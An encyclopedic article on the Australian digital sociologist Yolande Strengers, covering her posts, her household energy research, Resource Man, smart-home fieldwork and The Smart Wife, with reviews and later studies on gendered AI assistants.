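# Yolande Strengers: Career and Research, from Household Energy to Human-like AI

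## Education, posts and field of research

Yolande Strengers is an Australian digital sociologist and professor of digital technology and society at Monash University in Melbourne. She studies how people live with new technology at home, including voice assistants, household robots and smart meters, which record electricity or water use at short intervals and send the data to the supplier. Energy researchers know her mainly for Resource Man, her name for the consumer the energy industry imagines, who is rational, reads data and is keen on technology. She is more widely known for *The Smart Wife* (2020), her book with Jenny Kennedy of RMIT University about feminised assistants, robots and devices.

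### Degrees and posts at RMIT

Strengers earned a Bachelor of Arts in geography from Monash University, in the Dean's Scholars Program. The university dates the award to January 2001. She worked in communications in the energy and sustainability industry before becoming an academic. In *Being provocative with practice theory*, a July 2016 University of Brighton interview, she linked that background in public relations and media to her interest in getting research through to policymakers and companies.

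Her doctoral research at RMIT, also in Melbourne, ran from 2006 to 2009 and dealt with smart metering and everyday household routines. The thesis is dated 2009, but RMIT awarded the degree in March 2010, so either year may appear as the date of her doctorate. She also holds an RMIT Master of Social Science in international urban and environmental management, which was awarded in August 2012, unusually after her PhD.

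Monash University's *Digital Sociologist joins Faculty of IT and the Emerging Technologies Lab* lists her next three posts at RMIT: Vice Chancellor's Research Fellow and then Senior Research Fellow at the Centre for Urban Research, and finally associate professor in the School of Global, Urban and Social Studies. During the first part of this period she published the book *Smart Energy Technologies in Everyday Life* (2013). The Australian Research Council (ARC), the government body that has paid for much of her work since, funded the senior fellowship through a Discovery Early Career Researcher Award. *Discovery Early Career Researcher Award*, an entry in Research Link Australia's national database of researchers and grants, lists the award as A$370,000 for a project on automated home cooling that ran from 2015 to June 2018.

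By 2016 she was leading a research program at RMIT, Beyond Behaviour Change, with her colleague Cecily Maller. She was also an International Visiting Fellow at the DEMAND Centre at Lancaster University in England, where she gave a talk, *What's mobile* (2016), on how remote control and data links extend the home beyond its walls. Her slides for another talk that year, *Plugging the gap* (2016), list her funders as electricity distributors and transmission businesses, consumer advocacy groups, public housing agencies and developers, and the ARC. The energy industry was therefore paying for some of her research while she criticised its picture of its customers. This may partly explain the form her criticism takes. In the Brighton interview she said she wanted a research program that went past critique to "what else could be done that was actually productive".

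### Monash University since 2019

Strengers moved to Monash's Faculty of Information Technology in 2019 to lead the Energy Futures theme in the Emerging Technologies Research Lab. She was still an associate professor, the rank below full professor in Australia. The lab belongs jointly to the IT faculty and the faculty of art, design and architecture, and its other themes at the time were future mobilities, public space, e-waste and design for wellbeing. She brought a newly won Australian Research Council (ARC) grant for a project on future household electricity demand, which she led with Professor Sarah Pink. Research Link Australia lists A$738,130 in ARC funding for the project from October 2019 to December 2023.

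Strengers is a sociologist in a computing faculty, which is uncommon. In *Women Leading Tech*, a 2022 interview with the Australian marketing and media magazine B&T, she said she had arrived by "a completely different pathway to what many of my colleagues have". But she was familiar with human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computing devices and how to design them. In 2019 she and four co-authors, including Kennedy, won a Best Paper Award at CHI, the International Conference on Human Factors in Computing Systems.

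The faculty soon also appointed Strengers its first associate dean of equity, diversity and inclusion, a post that covered its equity policies for staff and students. Monash University's announcement, *Yolande Strengers appointed associate dean of equity, diversity and inclusion*, dates from before September 2020, since *The Smart Wife* had not yet been released. She already chaired the faculty's equity committee. She also helped design Superbots, a Monash Tech School program in which girls work hands-on with AI agents. In 2021 she won the education and research category of the Women Leading Tech awards. According to Monash University's *Yolande Strengers wins at the women leading tech awards*, the judges cited her research on the gender and sustainability effects of technology and the media attention *The Smart Wife* had attracted.

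Strengers was promoted to full professor between early 2022 and mid-February 2023, probably in 2022. Nobody seems to have published the exact date. B&T called her an associate professor in an interview that appeared around February 2022. Monash University's *Celebrating the winners of the 2022 Dean's Awards* calls her "Professor", as does Energy Consumers Australia's *Energy transition at risk unless future needs of consumers are better understood* (2023), a media release of 15 February 2023. The author note to Dahlgren and Strengers's *Future home havens* (2023), which Monash carried in March 2023, has "Associate Professor". That title probably comes from an outdated biography, since both earlier documents use "Professor".

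Sources also disagree about her current roles because some biographies are out of date. As of May 2026, Monash lists her as a professor, an ARC Future Fellow, Director (Research) of the Monash Energy Institute, and an associate director of the Emerging Technologies Research Lab, responsible for energy futures. *Yolande Strengers*, a profile by ADM+S, a research centre she belongs to, instead lists her as Associate Dean of Equity, Diversity and Inclusion and an associate director of the Energy Institute, responsible for its consumers theme. A 2025 profile from the Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator (GESDA), where she sits on the Anticipation Committee, lists the same two posts.

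Strengers did hold the deanship and the consumers post, but she has left both. Monash University's *Award-winning digital sociologist and HCI expert appointed Director (Research)*, which announced her promotion within the Energy Institute from 2025, describes both in the past tense. The institute brings together Monash's energy researchers and works with companies and public bodies on the electricity system. Its director of research sets its research priorities. By the time of her appointment, she had secured A$11 million in external research funding, more than A$8 million of it for energy. Her Future Fellowship, for work on home helper robots, started in June 2025 and runs to 2029.

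### The ADM+S centre

The older profile comes from the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (ADM+S). Automated decision-making means using software, including AI, to make decisions or help people make them, for instance about who receives a welfare payment. RMIT hosts the centre, and eight other Australian universities, including Monash, run nodes of the centre. Its partners outside universities include Google Australia, the telecommunications company Telstra, the Australian Red Cross and AlgorithmWatch, a German watchdog group. UNSW Sydney, which runs one of the nodes, lists four research programs (people, data, machines and institutions) and four areas of application (health, social services, mobilities, and news and media).

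The Australian Research Council's grant record, *ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society* (2019), now shows a term from August 2020 to August 2027 and a value of A$31.8 million. ADM+S's *Membership Policy* (2025) gives the originally planned funding period, 2020 to 2026.

Strengers is an associate investigator at the Monash node. Under the membership policy, associate investigators work on particular ADM+S projects with specific deliverables and contribute expertise in their own area. The leader of a node nominates them, and the centre's executive decides. They rank below chief investigators, who are senior researchers responsible for the centre's strategy and for supervising its staff. According to the policy, associates are typically people for whom the higher level does not suit "for logistical or strategic reasons". They may apply for a small amount of travel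 money. Strengers's job is at Monash, and her title means that the centre considers her research relevant to its own. ADM+S's *Associate Investigators* also lists Kennedy and Kari Dahlgren, a Monash anthropologist who has written with Strengers about energy.

### What a digital sociologist does

Digital sociologists study how digital technology becomes part of social life. Some analyse large sets of online data, but Strengers mostly uses ethnography, visiting, observing and interviewing people where they live. She also draws on human geography and on science and technology studies, which examines how societies and technologies shape each other. She asks how people use a device, including who set it up, who gave up on it, what the household did before, and what it now regards as normal.

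People find it hard to describe routines they no longer notice, and several studies Strengers co-wrote try to get around this. For a 2017 article, the researchers asked international students who had recently moved to Melbourne to keep "practice memory" scrapbooks about staying warm and cool, so that habits from home could be compared with those of the new city. A 2022 article describes a card game about weather, household chores and renewable energy. The researchers deliberately left the cards unrefined, some incomplete or irrelevant, because players who correct or argue with a card reveal knowledge that a direct question would miss. A study of eating on a university campus, published in 2021, combined ordinary focus groups with maps of food outlets and a moderated Facebook group.

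Work like this can show that people do something and how it makes sense to them, but it is poor at showing how many people do it. The groups are small, and people who agree to let a researcher into their home or to play a card game about energy may well be more interested in the subject than their neighbours. Her findings are therefore strongest where they contradict a general assumption, since a handful of households can be enough to show that not everyone behaves as forecast. They are weaker as estimates of what a population will do.

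### Social practice theory

Social practice theory unites this research. Strengers told the Brighton interviewers that she came across it during her doctorate, in *Comfort, Cleanliness and Convenience* by the British sociologist Elizabeth Shove. By Strengers's account, households use most of their energy and water to keep comfortable and clean, so she turned a project about smart meters into one about heating, cooling, washing and laundering, and whether the meters changed how people did these things.

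Practice theorists study shared activities and treat individual choices as secondary. An activity such as cooling a house or doing the laundry has three ingredients: materials (equipment, pipes, buildings), skills, and meanings (people's sense of what the activity is for and what counts as doing it properly). A practice lasts as long as many people keep combining these in roughly the same way, and it changes when one of the ingredients changes.

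Behavioural researchers and practice theorists ask different questions about the daily shower. A behavioural researcher asks why a person showers for ten minutes when five would do, and looks for the answer in that person's attitudes, knowledge and sensitivity to price. The remedies are therefore a bathroom timer, a higher tariff or a display that shows what the water cost. A practice theorist asks how showering every day became normal. Part of the answer is plumbing, since few people shower daily without piped hot water and a cubicle. Part is a standard of cleanliness that makes people feel unfit for company if they last washed the day before yesterday. The rest is routine, because a shower fits between waking and leaving for work in a way that a bath does not. On this view, cutting a shower from ten minutes to five changes only a detail, because the larger demand for hot water comes from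 the daily habit, which timers and tariffs do not change.

A behavioural researcher could fairly reply that a model of choice can include pipes and standards of cleanliness as constraints, and that people with identical bathrooms still take showers of very different lengths, which suggests that individual attitudes matter. This argument explains differences between households well, but it is less helpful in explaining why almost everyone in a society came to wash daily within a few generations, which is the slower kind of change that Strengers cares about. The disagreement matters in practice because it determines whether to intervene in what customers know and pay, or in building design, working hours and ideas of decency.

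Practice theory also affects who is held responsible for consumption. Julie Clarke's doctoral thesis on household water use in New Zealand, *Fluid practices* (2022), contrasts the practice view, in which responsibility is dispersed and collective, with a policy tradition that assigns it to consumers, who are assumed to be rational and to need only the right information. Dispersed responsibility is awkward for anyone who wants change, because no single party is obviously the one to act. Strengers has responded by trying to influence the people who write policies and design products. She seldom mentions practice theory to them. She said at Brighton that she prefers "provocative concepts that disrupt their way of thinking", and Resource Man is the main one.

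Strengers has extended practice theory as well as applied it. A 2016 article she co-wrote from research with Sydney households argues that energy policy assumes a human, adult and rational consumer. It proposes counting babies, pets, pests and pool pumps as participants in the practices that use energy. Practice theorists disagree about whether a dog can perform a practice or merely prompts its owner to leave the air conditioner on. Strengers told the Brighton interviewers that she leaned towards giving animals a role of their own, because owners respond to what their pets do. She also conceded that when talking about pets to an audience used to technology forecasts, "the danger is you don't get taken seriously."

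Strengers takes the same approach to AI as she took to household energy. After studying how smart meters affected washing and cooling, she now studies how voice assistants and robots affect housework, care and company, and expectations about who provides them. In Monash University's *Globally-renowned digital sociologist receives $1M Future Fellowship*, she says she is interested in what human-like AI means for "human practices involving care, intimacy and social interaction".

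## Household energy research at RMIT

### Smart meters and domestic routines

Strengers's doctoral thesis, *Bridging the divide between resource management and everyday life* (2009), studied how usage data and changing prices, which smart meters allowed suppliers to send into the home, affected heating, cooling and washing. The divide in the title is between suppliers, who count kilowatt hours and litres and run demand management programs to cut consumption or move it to off-peak hours, and households, who want clean clothes and a bearable bedroom in a heatwave. Her participants had an in-home display (a small screen showing the household's usage), variable prices, or both.

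Strengers presented preliminary findings in December 2008 at OZCHI, the Australasian conference on human-computer interaction. In *Smart metering demand management programs* (Strengers 2008), she borrowed three terms from the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu. Habitus is the set of dispositions people absorb from their upbringing and surroundings, which make a certain way of doing things feel natural. A field is an arena of social life with its own rules and stakes, and capital is whatever counts as an advantage there. Strengers treated resource management and domestic life as competing fields. She argued that program designers overlooked people's ingrained expectations of comfort and cleanliness and tried only to meet them more efficiently, even as those expectations changed.

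Her paper for the 2011 CHI conference covered three Australian programs that used displays to give households feedback on their energy and water use. By then she was writing about practices such as showering, laundering and cooling. Designers of these systems imagined householders weighing the costs and benefits of each use, but the units meant little to many participants, and kilowatt hours became "kilowattevers" in the interviews. The coloured lights on some displays could reassure people about using appliances they had felt guilty about. One participant had worried about using the clothes dryer so much, but decided it was fine because "it doesn't make it scream red".

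Men and women also tended to use the displays differently. Strengers tried to recruit whole households, and some women joined reluctantly. One told her that the display had "nothing to do with me". In her 2013 book, Strengers recounts a case from the thesis in which an engineer checked his home's electricity and water use every day through a website at work. He had little say over the activities that produced the data. His wife, who was at home doing the laundry and cleaning, found his checking "sort of funny" and carried on much as before.

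An evaluator who surveyed only the account holder could easily miss this. Strengers's samples were too small to show how common it is, but researchers elsewhere had similar results. In Britain, Hargreaves and colleagues found that one person, more likely to be a man, often dominated the display. In an American study by Pierce and colleagues, no participant tried out the free energy monitor.

### Beyond Behaviour Change

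The research program that Strengers led with Cecily Maller at RMIT's Centre for Urban Research was named after the approach it opposed, behaviour change. Wilhite and Ling set out the behavioural reasoning for energy feedback in 1995, in which more feedback raises awareness, which changes behaviour and so cuts consumption. Strengers and Maller wanted to change practices instead. According to Strengers, the program worked with technical experts and did research on energy reforms, housing policy and smart technology.

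In a 2011 article, Strengers and Maller described what people in a pricing trial did when their supplier warned them that electricity would be very expensive that afternoon. Some went to the beach, and others hung a wet sheet in front of a fan. Participants called air conditioning a "necessary evil", and some thought it noisy, unhealthy or unnatural. A behavioural campaign would encourage these people to adjust the thermostat by a degree or two, whereas the practice approach would protect the alternatives they already have, such as shade, windows that open and knowledge of how to get through a hot day without air conditioning.

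Maller also led a study of "green" renovations. Owners installed insulation and efficient appliances but also added bathrooms or extended the living area, so they could follow the official advice and still end up with a home that needed more energy.

Strengers and Maller edited a book on how to act on such findings, *Social Practices, Intervention and Sustainability* (2015). This is difficult when responsibility is spread across departments. Building codes and school hours, for example, are usually handled by departments whose staff do not see energy as part of their work.

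### The Smart Utopia and Resource Man

*Smart Energy Technologies in Everyday Life* (2013) critiques how the energy industry imagines the future. The book examines a vision that Strengers found in documents from governments, utilities and consultants around the world. In this "Smart Utopia", as she calls it, data and information technology will cut emissions and smooth out peaks in demand while customers keep or even improve their way of life. Strengers says in the preface that the book is not a report on her own fieldwork, although later chapters quote from her interviews.

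Resource Man is the customer who is supposed to make this work. Strengers based him on more than 50 consumer research reports covering a total of over 100,000 residential and small-business customers. He uses his energy data to choose tariffs and run his appliances efficiently, or lets automated devices do it for him. She made him male partly because he resembles the engineers, economists and computer scientists who imagine him, and partly because descriptions of his life leave out most housework, which women still mostly do. In an unusually specific description, the market research firm Zpryme said the "new energy consumer" was most likely a man of 27 to 35 with a degree and a household income of US$70,000 to US$100,000, and put such consumers at 11–13% of American adults.

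Resource Man is a composite, and Strengers admits that treating the industry's many plans as one vision is a simplification. Consultants divide customers into segments with names like "senior savers" and "green boomers", and one IBM report expected more than 30% of people to ignore the choices on offer. This suggests that the industry doesn't see every customer as Resource Man, but Strengers argues that the segments are less varied than they look, because the researchers ask mainly about prices, products, service and the environment. They seldom ask about laundry or dinner, so they learn little about why people use energy. IBM's 2011 survey also gave reason to doubt that Resource Man was common, since more than 60% of respondents did not know what "smart meter" or "smart grid" meant.

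The second half of the book covers four strategies for changing household demand: feedback, dynamic pricing, automation and micro-generation (making power at home, usually with solar panels). She argues that feedback steers people towards a short list of approved actions and makes everything else look non-negotiable. For example, a household may switch to cold water for the laundry without asking why it washes so often.

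Automated devices can help people coordinate their routines, but their makers also sell them as a source of luxury, which may raise energy consumption. Some are so complicated that householders either reject them or take up installing and maintaining them as do-it-yourself work. Strengers also found that generating power at home could raise or lower electricity use. Some people with solar panels compared making electricity to gardening or cooking.

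Strengers is much more positive about critical peak pricing, a form of dynamic pricing in which a supplier typically charges 10 to 40 times the off-peak rate for two to five hours on 12 to 20 days a year, and warns customers about a day ahead. Rare peaks are expensive to serve. About 15% of the capacity in Australia's National Electricity Market was needed for a total of only four days a year. In trials, households cut their use sharply, often by turning off the air conditioner on the hottest days, when they would seem to need it most. Someone at an Australian electricity company told her that this was "almost irrational".

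Strengers thinks price alone cannot explain why households cut their electricity use at peak times. She argues that a warning leads people to treat the peak as an exceptional event, like a storm or a blackout, and they are used to rearranging their day for those. Participants she interviewed in New South Wales lit candles, played games or took the family out to dinner. The best evidence for her view comes from EnergyAustralia's Strategic Pricing Study, in which a group that received warnings without any change in price still cut its peak use by 11% overall and 13% in summer.

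However, a similar group in California's Statewide Pricing Pilot showed a small, unstable or insignificant response. Some analysts suspect that Californians had little left to cut after years of conservation campaigns during an energy crisis. If they are right, warnings may become less effective when people hear too many of them. In some American trials, households that also faced the higher price maintained and even increased their response over several years, which suggests that the financial incentive accounts for a good part of the response.

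### Family routines and smart plugs

Larissa Nicholls, another researcher at the Centre for Urban Research, worked with Strengers on how such programs would suit different kinds of household. *Changing Demand* (Nicholls and Strengers 2014) drew on interviews with 44 families to examine how flexible energy use is in homes with children. That flexibility matters for time-of-use pricing, where electricity costs more at busy times every day.

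Time-of-use tariffs are hard for families with children to respond to. Residential demand rises as people come home from work, which is also when children need dinner, a bath and bed. In her 2013 book, Strengers had used the sociologist Dale Southerton's term "hot spots" for the crowded hours around fixed events such as school and meals. Parents can run the dishwasher later, but they cannot delay a young child's dinner until late evening. A family might enjoy going out for the evening during a critical peak, which happens only a dozen or so times a year, but time-of-use pricing would require a similar effort every weekday.

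The industry promotes "set-and-forget" devices as a way to shift energy use while parents are busy, and Siemens claimed in 2014 that smart-home technology could save up to 30% of energy costs without loss of comfort. In *Smart home control* (2017), Nicholls, Strengers and Sergio Tirado tested cheaper products sold in shops, mainly smart light bulbs and plugs. Energy Consumers Australia funded the project, which ran from July 2016 to May 2017 and included "energy vulnerable" households as well as others. Forty households in Victoria and South Australia, with 56 participants, received devices to install themselves. The researchers watched the installation in six more households.

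*Saving energy in the smart home*, a set of slides by Strengers, reports that 26% of households never tried to install the devices, 24% tried and failed, 24% got them working but gave them up, and 26% were still using them. The slide refers to the self-install trial, but these percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of households out of 40. They do fit 12, 11, 11 and 12 out of 46, so they probably cover everyone in the study. In the Centre for Urban Research's press release on the results, *Smart home technology not brightest way save energy*, lead author Nicholls blamed usability problems, saying it was not as simple as plugging in the devices and downloading the app.

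People who did use the devices often wanted comfort. They dimmed the bulbs to create a mood, and one participant used a smart plug to turn on an electric heater in the empty house before coming home, to avoid the "discomfort of being freezing in the house on entry". These customers used the devices much as the advertising suggested. The researchers had also analysed the marketing of such products, which focused on comfort, convenience, security and personalisation, with energy saving a minor theme.

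The failure rate probably depends on who takes part. In an article on One Step Off The Grid, an Australian energy website, the researchers said they had deliberately recruited beyond "tech-savvy, early adopter types". Efficiency Vermont's *Smart lighting & smart hub DIY install* describes an American pilot in which highly motivated volunteers were largely able to install carefully chosen products on their own. Together, the results suggest that a company should not use a trial with enthusiasts to predict what its other customers will do. The Australian figures are a better guide to ordinary households, but 46 volunteers are too few for a national estimate, and the products are now about ten years old.

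### Testing the Resource Man argument

In *Is the Resource Man coming home* (2017), Verkade and Höffken looked for Resource Man in a Dutch energy cooperative whose members already cared about energy and had access to an online monitoring platform. They considered these the best conditions for finding him. They studied how members monitored energy, planned its use and shared it. Members did not keep up any of these activities during the project.

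This is good evidence against expecting the average customer to manage energy through a screen, although a better platform might have held the members' attention for longer. Verkade and Höffken propose the term "e-practices" for a wider range of involvement, which includes taking part in a collective and generating, trading, storing or discussing energy. They do not conclude that people are indifferent to energy.

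An energy economist could accept all this and still recommend displays and tariffs, because they can save energy even if Resource Man is rare. Strengers reports that reviews of feedback studies going back to the 1970s found savings of 5–15%, while large trials and cost-benefit analyses of smart meters put them at 0–5%. If 12% of customers fit Zpryme's description and each cut consumption by 15%, while the rest did nothing, the average saving would be 1.8%, within the range for large trials. That could be worthwhile for a supplier with millions of customers if the displays were cheap enough.

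Controlled trials also deal with part of her worry that feedback can encourage consumption. If researchers compare all the homes that have displays with similar homes that don't, the average already includes people who ran the dryer more because the light stayed green. Strengers quotes the feedback specialist Sarah Darby, who warned that savings are often "steps taken down an upward-moving escalator". Demand also rises in homes without displays, so a saving measured against them is real, though it may be small compared with the growth in demand from larger houses and new appliances.

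Small qualitative studies are useful here because they can show where that growth comes from and why feedback does so little to stop it. The problem has also continued since the early displays. In a later field study of 15 households, Perera, Randika and colleagues write that people still find such systems difficult to use in relation to their everyday lives. But interviews cannot establish how much electricity a program saves, and they are weak evidence about which part of it caused the saving. To find out how much of the response to critical peak pricing is due to the warning, researchers would have to randomly assign households to receive the same warnings with different price increases, including none.

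## Smart-home fieldwork and The Smart Wife

### The 31 households

Strengers used her ARC fellowship on automated home cooling to study the smart home as a whole. A smart home has networked devices that people can automate or control remotely or by voice. The researchers analysed 272 magazine and online articles to find out what the industry was promising. *The 3Ps* (Strengers, Kennedy and colleagues, 2018) reports that they also interviewed 14 people in the industry and visited 31 households that already had smart devices. On these visits, Strengers and Larissa Nicholls, who had led the smart-plug trial, interviewed 42 people and asked residents to show them around their technology.

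These homes were unusual. Most had at least one adult, usually a man, who worked in technology or engineering, and of the 24 households that disclosed their income, 21 earned more than about A$104,000 a year. Some homes had only a robot vacuum cleaner, while others had professionally installed systems that ran the lighting, security and garden irrigation. The interviewees were 25 men and 17 women, even though the researchers had specifically encouraged women to take part and sought out three who had set up their own systems.

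Intel, the American chip maker, then commissioned an analysis of the household interviews and funded it with a gift. Its plans for "ambient computing", in which devices work in the background of a home, centred on protection, productivity and pleasure, and the company wanted to know how these applied in Australia. *Protection, Productivity and Pleasure in the Smart Home* (Strengers, Kennedy and colleagues, 2019) presented the results and won a Best Paper Award at CHI. Melissa Gregg, a principal engineer at Intel, was a co-author.

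Jenny Kennedy, of RMIT's Digital Ethnography Research Centre, worked on the analysis. She had co-written a 2015 article about "digital housekeepers", the people who set up, update and repair a household's devices, and digital housekeeping became one of the paper's main themes.

Intel funded the research and supplied the three headings. Many of the paper's recommendations are about making smart homes appeal to more women, which would suit a company hoping to sell more such homes. But the researchers also warn that a solution with no smart technology may sometimes be far more appropriate, and their findings about the devices are often unflattering.

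### Who controlled the devices and who did the work

Householders talked about looking after children, pets and the house, often with cameras, but rarely used the word "protection". One father, whom the researchers call David, secretly watched his children to check whether they were doing their homework, and once came home because a dog's toy had jammed the doggy door. Strengers and colleagues interpret this as a way for men to do caring work through technology, a field men have traditionally been expected to be good at.

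The same equipment can give one person power over everyone else in the house. Several participants pointed out that a violent partner could use it to spy on people or lock them out. The researchers did not find such abuse in the homes they visited. They describe the danger to women as a "logical extension" of homes where one person, usually a man, controls the devices. They support this claim with other people's research on domestic violence.

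On productivity, people mostly described small conveniences, such as adding to a shopping list by voice while their hands were busy. Such conveniences mattered much more to Rachel, who had a debilitating disability and could use her phone to see who was at the door and let them in. Angela, a single mother and chief executive, used her Google Home to coordinate work and family. She doubted that automation would give her any rest and expected it "to give us more time to do more".

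Men did most of the digital housekeeping. Gabriel spent up to 12 hours a week on his smart-home "hobby", and Johnno's installing and monitoring took time away from other chores. Like Strengers's Resource Man, men also did most of the energy monitoring, but other people's routines and the energy-intensive pleasures of the smart home often undermined their efforts. Most of the women were less patient with glitches, and some found the online support forums unwelcoming.

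The researchers suggest that this tinkering could change how couples divide the housework, because men who spend time fixing the lights have less time for chores such as cooking. Johnno's case makes this plausible. However, they did not measure how long anyone spent on chores, and many early adopters would probably have spent the time on another hobby instead. Time diaries from before and after a household installs its devices would be better evidence.

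People enjoyed coloured lighting, music and showing off to guests, and the women were more enthusiastic about these uses. Ken and April took their Alexa to house parties and called it their "best friend". Angela had changed her assistants' feminine voices to a man's, partly because she did not want her two young sons to associate cleaning and administrative work with women. Strengers and Kennedy later wrote their book about feminine voices for domestic helpers.

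### The argument of *The Smart Wife*

*The Smart Wife* (Strengers and Kennedy, 2020) starts with "wifework", the domestic, caring and emotional work traditionally expected of wives. Women still do about 75% of the world's unpaid care and domestic work, but more of them now have paid jobs and fewer people marry or live with a partner, so many households lack someone to do this work. Strengers and Kennedy call this shortage a "wife drought" and argue that technology companies are selling a replacement, the smart wife.

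They say the main model for this replacement is the 1950s American housewife, who is white, middle-class, heterosexual and always pleasant. Linda Paxling of Lund University, who reviewed the book for *Tecnoscienza*, notes that it also covers assistants in China, India, Japan and South Korea, where designers tend to emphasise the traits of a timid, sexualised young woman or girl. Strengers and Kennedy also say that a feminine persona makes people more comfortable letting an internet-connected device into their home.

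The term covers a wide range of machines. The book moves from Rosie, the robot housekeeper in the cartoon *The Jetsons*, and the robot vacuum cleaners she helped inspire, to Pepper, a humanoid robot of ambiguous gender, then to Alexa and finally Harmony, a sex robot. Few of these do much housework. Strengers and Kennedy acknowledge that no device on the market could fold a fitted sheet or change a nappy.

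They allege several kinds of harm. Feminine assistants perpetuate the idea that domestic work belongs to women and is not worth much. People who get used to giving orders to a docile feminine machine may come to treat women the same way, a risk they consider especially serious with sex robots, which cannot refuse anything. When an assistant fails, users mock it in terms familiar from everyday sexism. The chapter on Alexa adds the environmental damage caused by selling ever more devices, and they also worry about how much technology companies learn by listening in people's homes.

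The book ends with a "manifesta", a feminist version of a manifesto. Its proposals include assistants that do not fit conventional ideas of gender, more women designing and coding them, ethical guidelines, and sex robots designed so that users must obtain affirmative consent. Strengers and Kennedy want society to value femininity more highly, so giving every assistant a male voice would not achieve their aim.

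They call this a reboot and do not want to abolish the smart wife. In a talk for the Institute for Gender and the Economy, a Canadian research centre, they said it was unrealistic to ask people to "divorce" her, because assistants are already in phones, televisions and speakers, and many people find them useful. They would rather put pressure on companies and regulators than on customers. Their fieldwork also gives a reason to keep the devices, since Rachel would have lost some of her independence without them.

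The environmental argument is harder to reconcile with a reboot. If assistants appealed to more women, companies would presumably sell more of them. Strengers and Kennedy reply that feminists can change the smart wife from within the market while also challenging the market itself. Their position is coherent, but it does not show that the reboot would reduce consumption.

### Reviews

Rottenberg (2020), reviewing *The Smart Wife* for *Times Higher Education*, called its critique "trenchant – if somewhat predictable". She was not surprised that companies had feminised machines made for housework. But she thought the book important because it showed how new technology reinforces the low value people place on domestic work and care, and she considered the decision to reform the devices pragmatic. Paxling found the book thought-provoking and enjoyable but wanted to go further. She argued that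 people should stop seeing these devices as technical fixes for the division of housework and begin to care for them as "beloved, relational artefacts".

The historian of technology Rachel Maines was much more critical. She accepted that the evidence for the security and privacy risks was solid, but found much speculation about how feminised devices affect people and very little about how to measure those effects. Her father-in-law, a millwright, believed that machines worked better when he swore at them, and she saw nothing sinister in that. She also asked why the book had not compared sex robots with the industrial robots that build cars, and could not see how a feminist reboot would reduce the risks.

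Swearing at a lathe may be a poor comparison, however. In a 2008 study of conversations with the chatbot Jabberwacky, De Angeli and Brahnam found that users' insults and sexual comments were unlike the curses people direct at faulty tools, and were more frequent and aggressive than in conversations between people. But the researchers concluded that users knew their words were harmless, which supports Maines's doubts about the effect on women.

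Maines was right that there was little evidence to test the argument against. *A Systematic Review of Ethical Concerns with Voice Assistants* (Seymour, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) covers 117 papers collected up to late 2021. Gender came up in 6 of the 14 theoretical papers, but Seymour and colleagues singled it out as a subject with too little empirical research.

The book's subject also brought Strengers recognition from people working in AI. In March 2021 she won the AI in Innovation category, meant for a ground-breaking AI process or technology, at the Women in AI Awards for Australia and New Zealand. In Monash University's *Yolande Strengers wins at the women in AI awards*, she said her work on voice assistants was a call for the social sciences and humanities to become "embedded in AI".

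Whether Maines's criticism still holds depends on the part of the argument in question. Companies may give assistants feminine voices without changing how users treat the assistants, and users may apply stereotypes to an assistant without changing how they behave towards women.

### Feminine voices and personas since 2020

The claim that companies designed voice assistants as feminine was well supported when the book came out. Abercrombie, Curry and colleagues (2021), in *Alexa, Google, Siri*, found that Alexa had only a female-sounding voice and that Google Assistant used one by default. Siri's standard voice was female in 17 of 21 languages, including American English.

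The assistants have changed since then. In March 2021 Apple announced that users would choose Siri's voice when setting up a device, as a 2019 UNESCO report had recommended. Amazon added a statement to its guidelines that Alexa has no gender. ChatGPT, which appeared two years after the book, offers voices with fairly neutral names such as Ember and Juniper, according to TechRadar's *Why are so many AI assistants female by default*. Many other assistants still start with a female voice. *New study! How visuals shape the way we perceive voice assistant gender* (2025) reports that listeners tended to hear even Quinn, Siri's gender-neutral voice, as female, especially when they saw a woman's portrait at the same time.

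Text chatbots may even come across as slightly masculine. For *A Cracked Mirror* (2026), Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri had 1,060 American adults hold short written conversations in October 2026 with one of three language models, instructed to come across as anything from "very masculine" (0) to "very feminine" (6). When the instruction was "neither masculine nor feminine" (3), participants rated the models 2.73 on average, or slightly masculine. Because the models were following an instruction, this does not show how they come across by default. But Fadaei and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people were more likely to see ChatGPT as male than as female.

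Some newer personas are feminine without being much like a 1950s housewife. The Star's *The voices of AI are telling us a lot* (2024) compares Sky, a ChatGPT voice OpenAI demonstrated that year, to Samantha, the AI in the film *Her*, who develops desires and friendships of her own. Others are closer to the sex robots discussed in a chapter of the book. *He, her, they robot* (Hook and Sassine, 2026) describes Ani, an anime-style companion added to the chatbot Grok in 2025, whose design encourages users to build up affection to unlock a sexual mode. *Sexualised synthetic personas encode and amplify gendered power asymmetries through voice* (Ross, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) reports a listening experiment with sexualised voices from a popular commercial platform. Participants more often described the female-coded voices as submissive and associated the male-coded ones with dominance.

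The book therefore describes general-purpose assistants less accurately than it did in 2020, but it describes the market for artificial companions well.

### How users treat gendered assistants

People readily apply gender stereotypes to AI, even when they know they are talking to a machine. One participant in the study by Fadaei and colleagues rated a chatbot meant to be "very feminine" as slightly masculine because it knew about mixed martial arts and sounded "like my husband or brother". Participants described the feminine style as warm, but some found it annoying or infantilising. These judgements of style do not show that anyone behaved differently as a result.

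*AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri, 2024) tested behaviour with the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, two players do best jointly if both cooperate, but each can gain more by betraying a partner who cooperates. The 402 participants saw their partner labelled as human or AI, and as male, female, non-binary or of no gender. They also predicted their partner's choice, which let the researchers distinguish people who betrayed a partner out of distrust from those who expected cooperation and exploited it. The study was published in *iScience* in December 2025.

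Participants cooperated with 55% of the AI partners labelled female, but only 40% of those labelled male. Exploitation motivated a larger share of betrayals when the partner was a female-labelled AI than for any other type of partner. This seems to support Strengers and Kennedy, but participants did not exploit only female partners at a high rate. With human and AI partners combined, the published percentages imply that they exploited about 20% of female partners, 22% of non-binary partners and 19% of those with no gender, compared with 11% of male partners. The male rate was lower apparently because participants did not trust male partners to cooperate. The results show that a gender label changes how people treat an AI, but they are weak evidence that a female label in particular encourages exploitation.

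*The Sound of Persuasion* reports a much larger experiment in which AI agents with male or female voices talked to 4,300 people by phone and tried to change their political views. The voice's gender made no difference overall, but female voices, unlike male ones, were less persuasive when they argued for positions that did not fit gender stereotypes.

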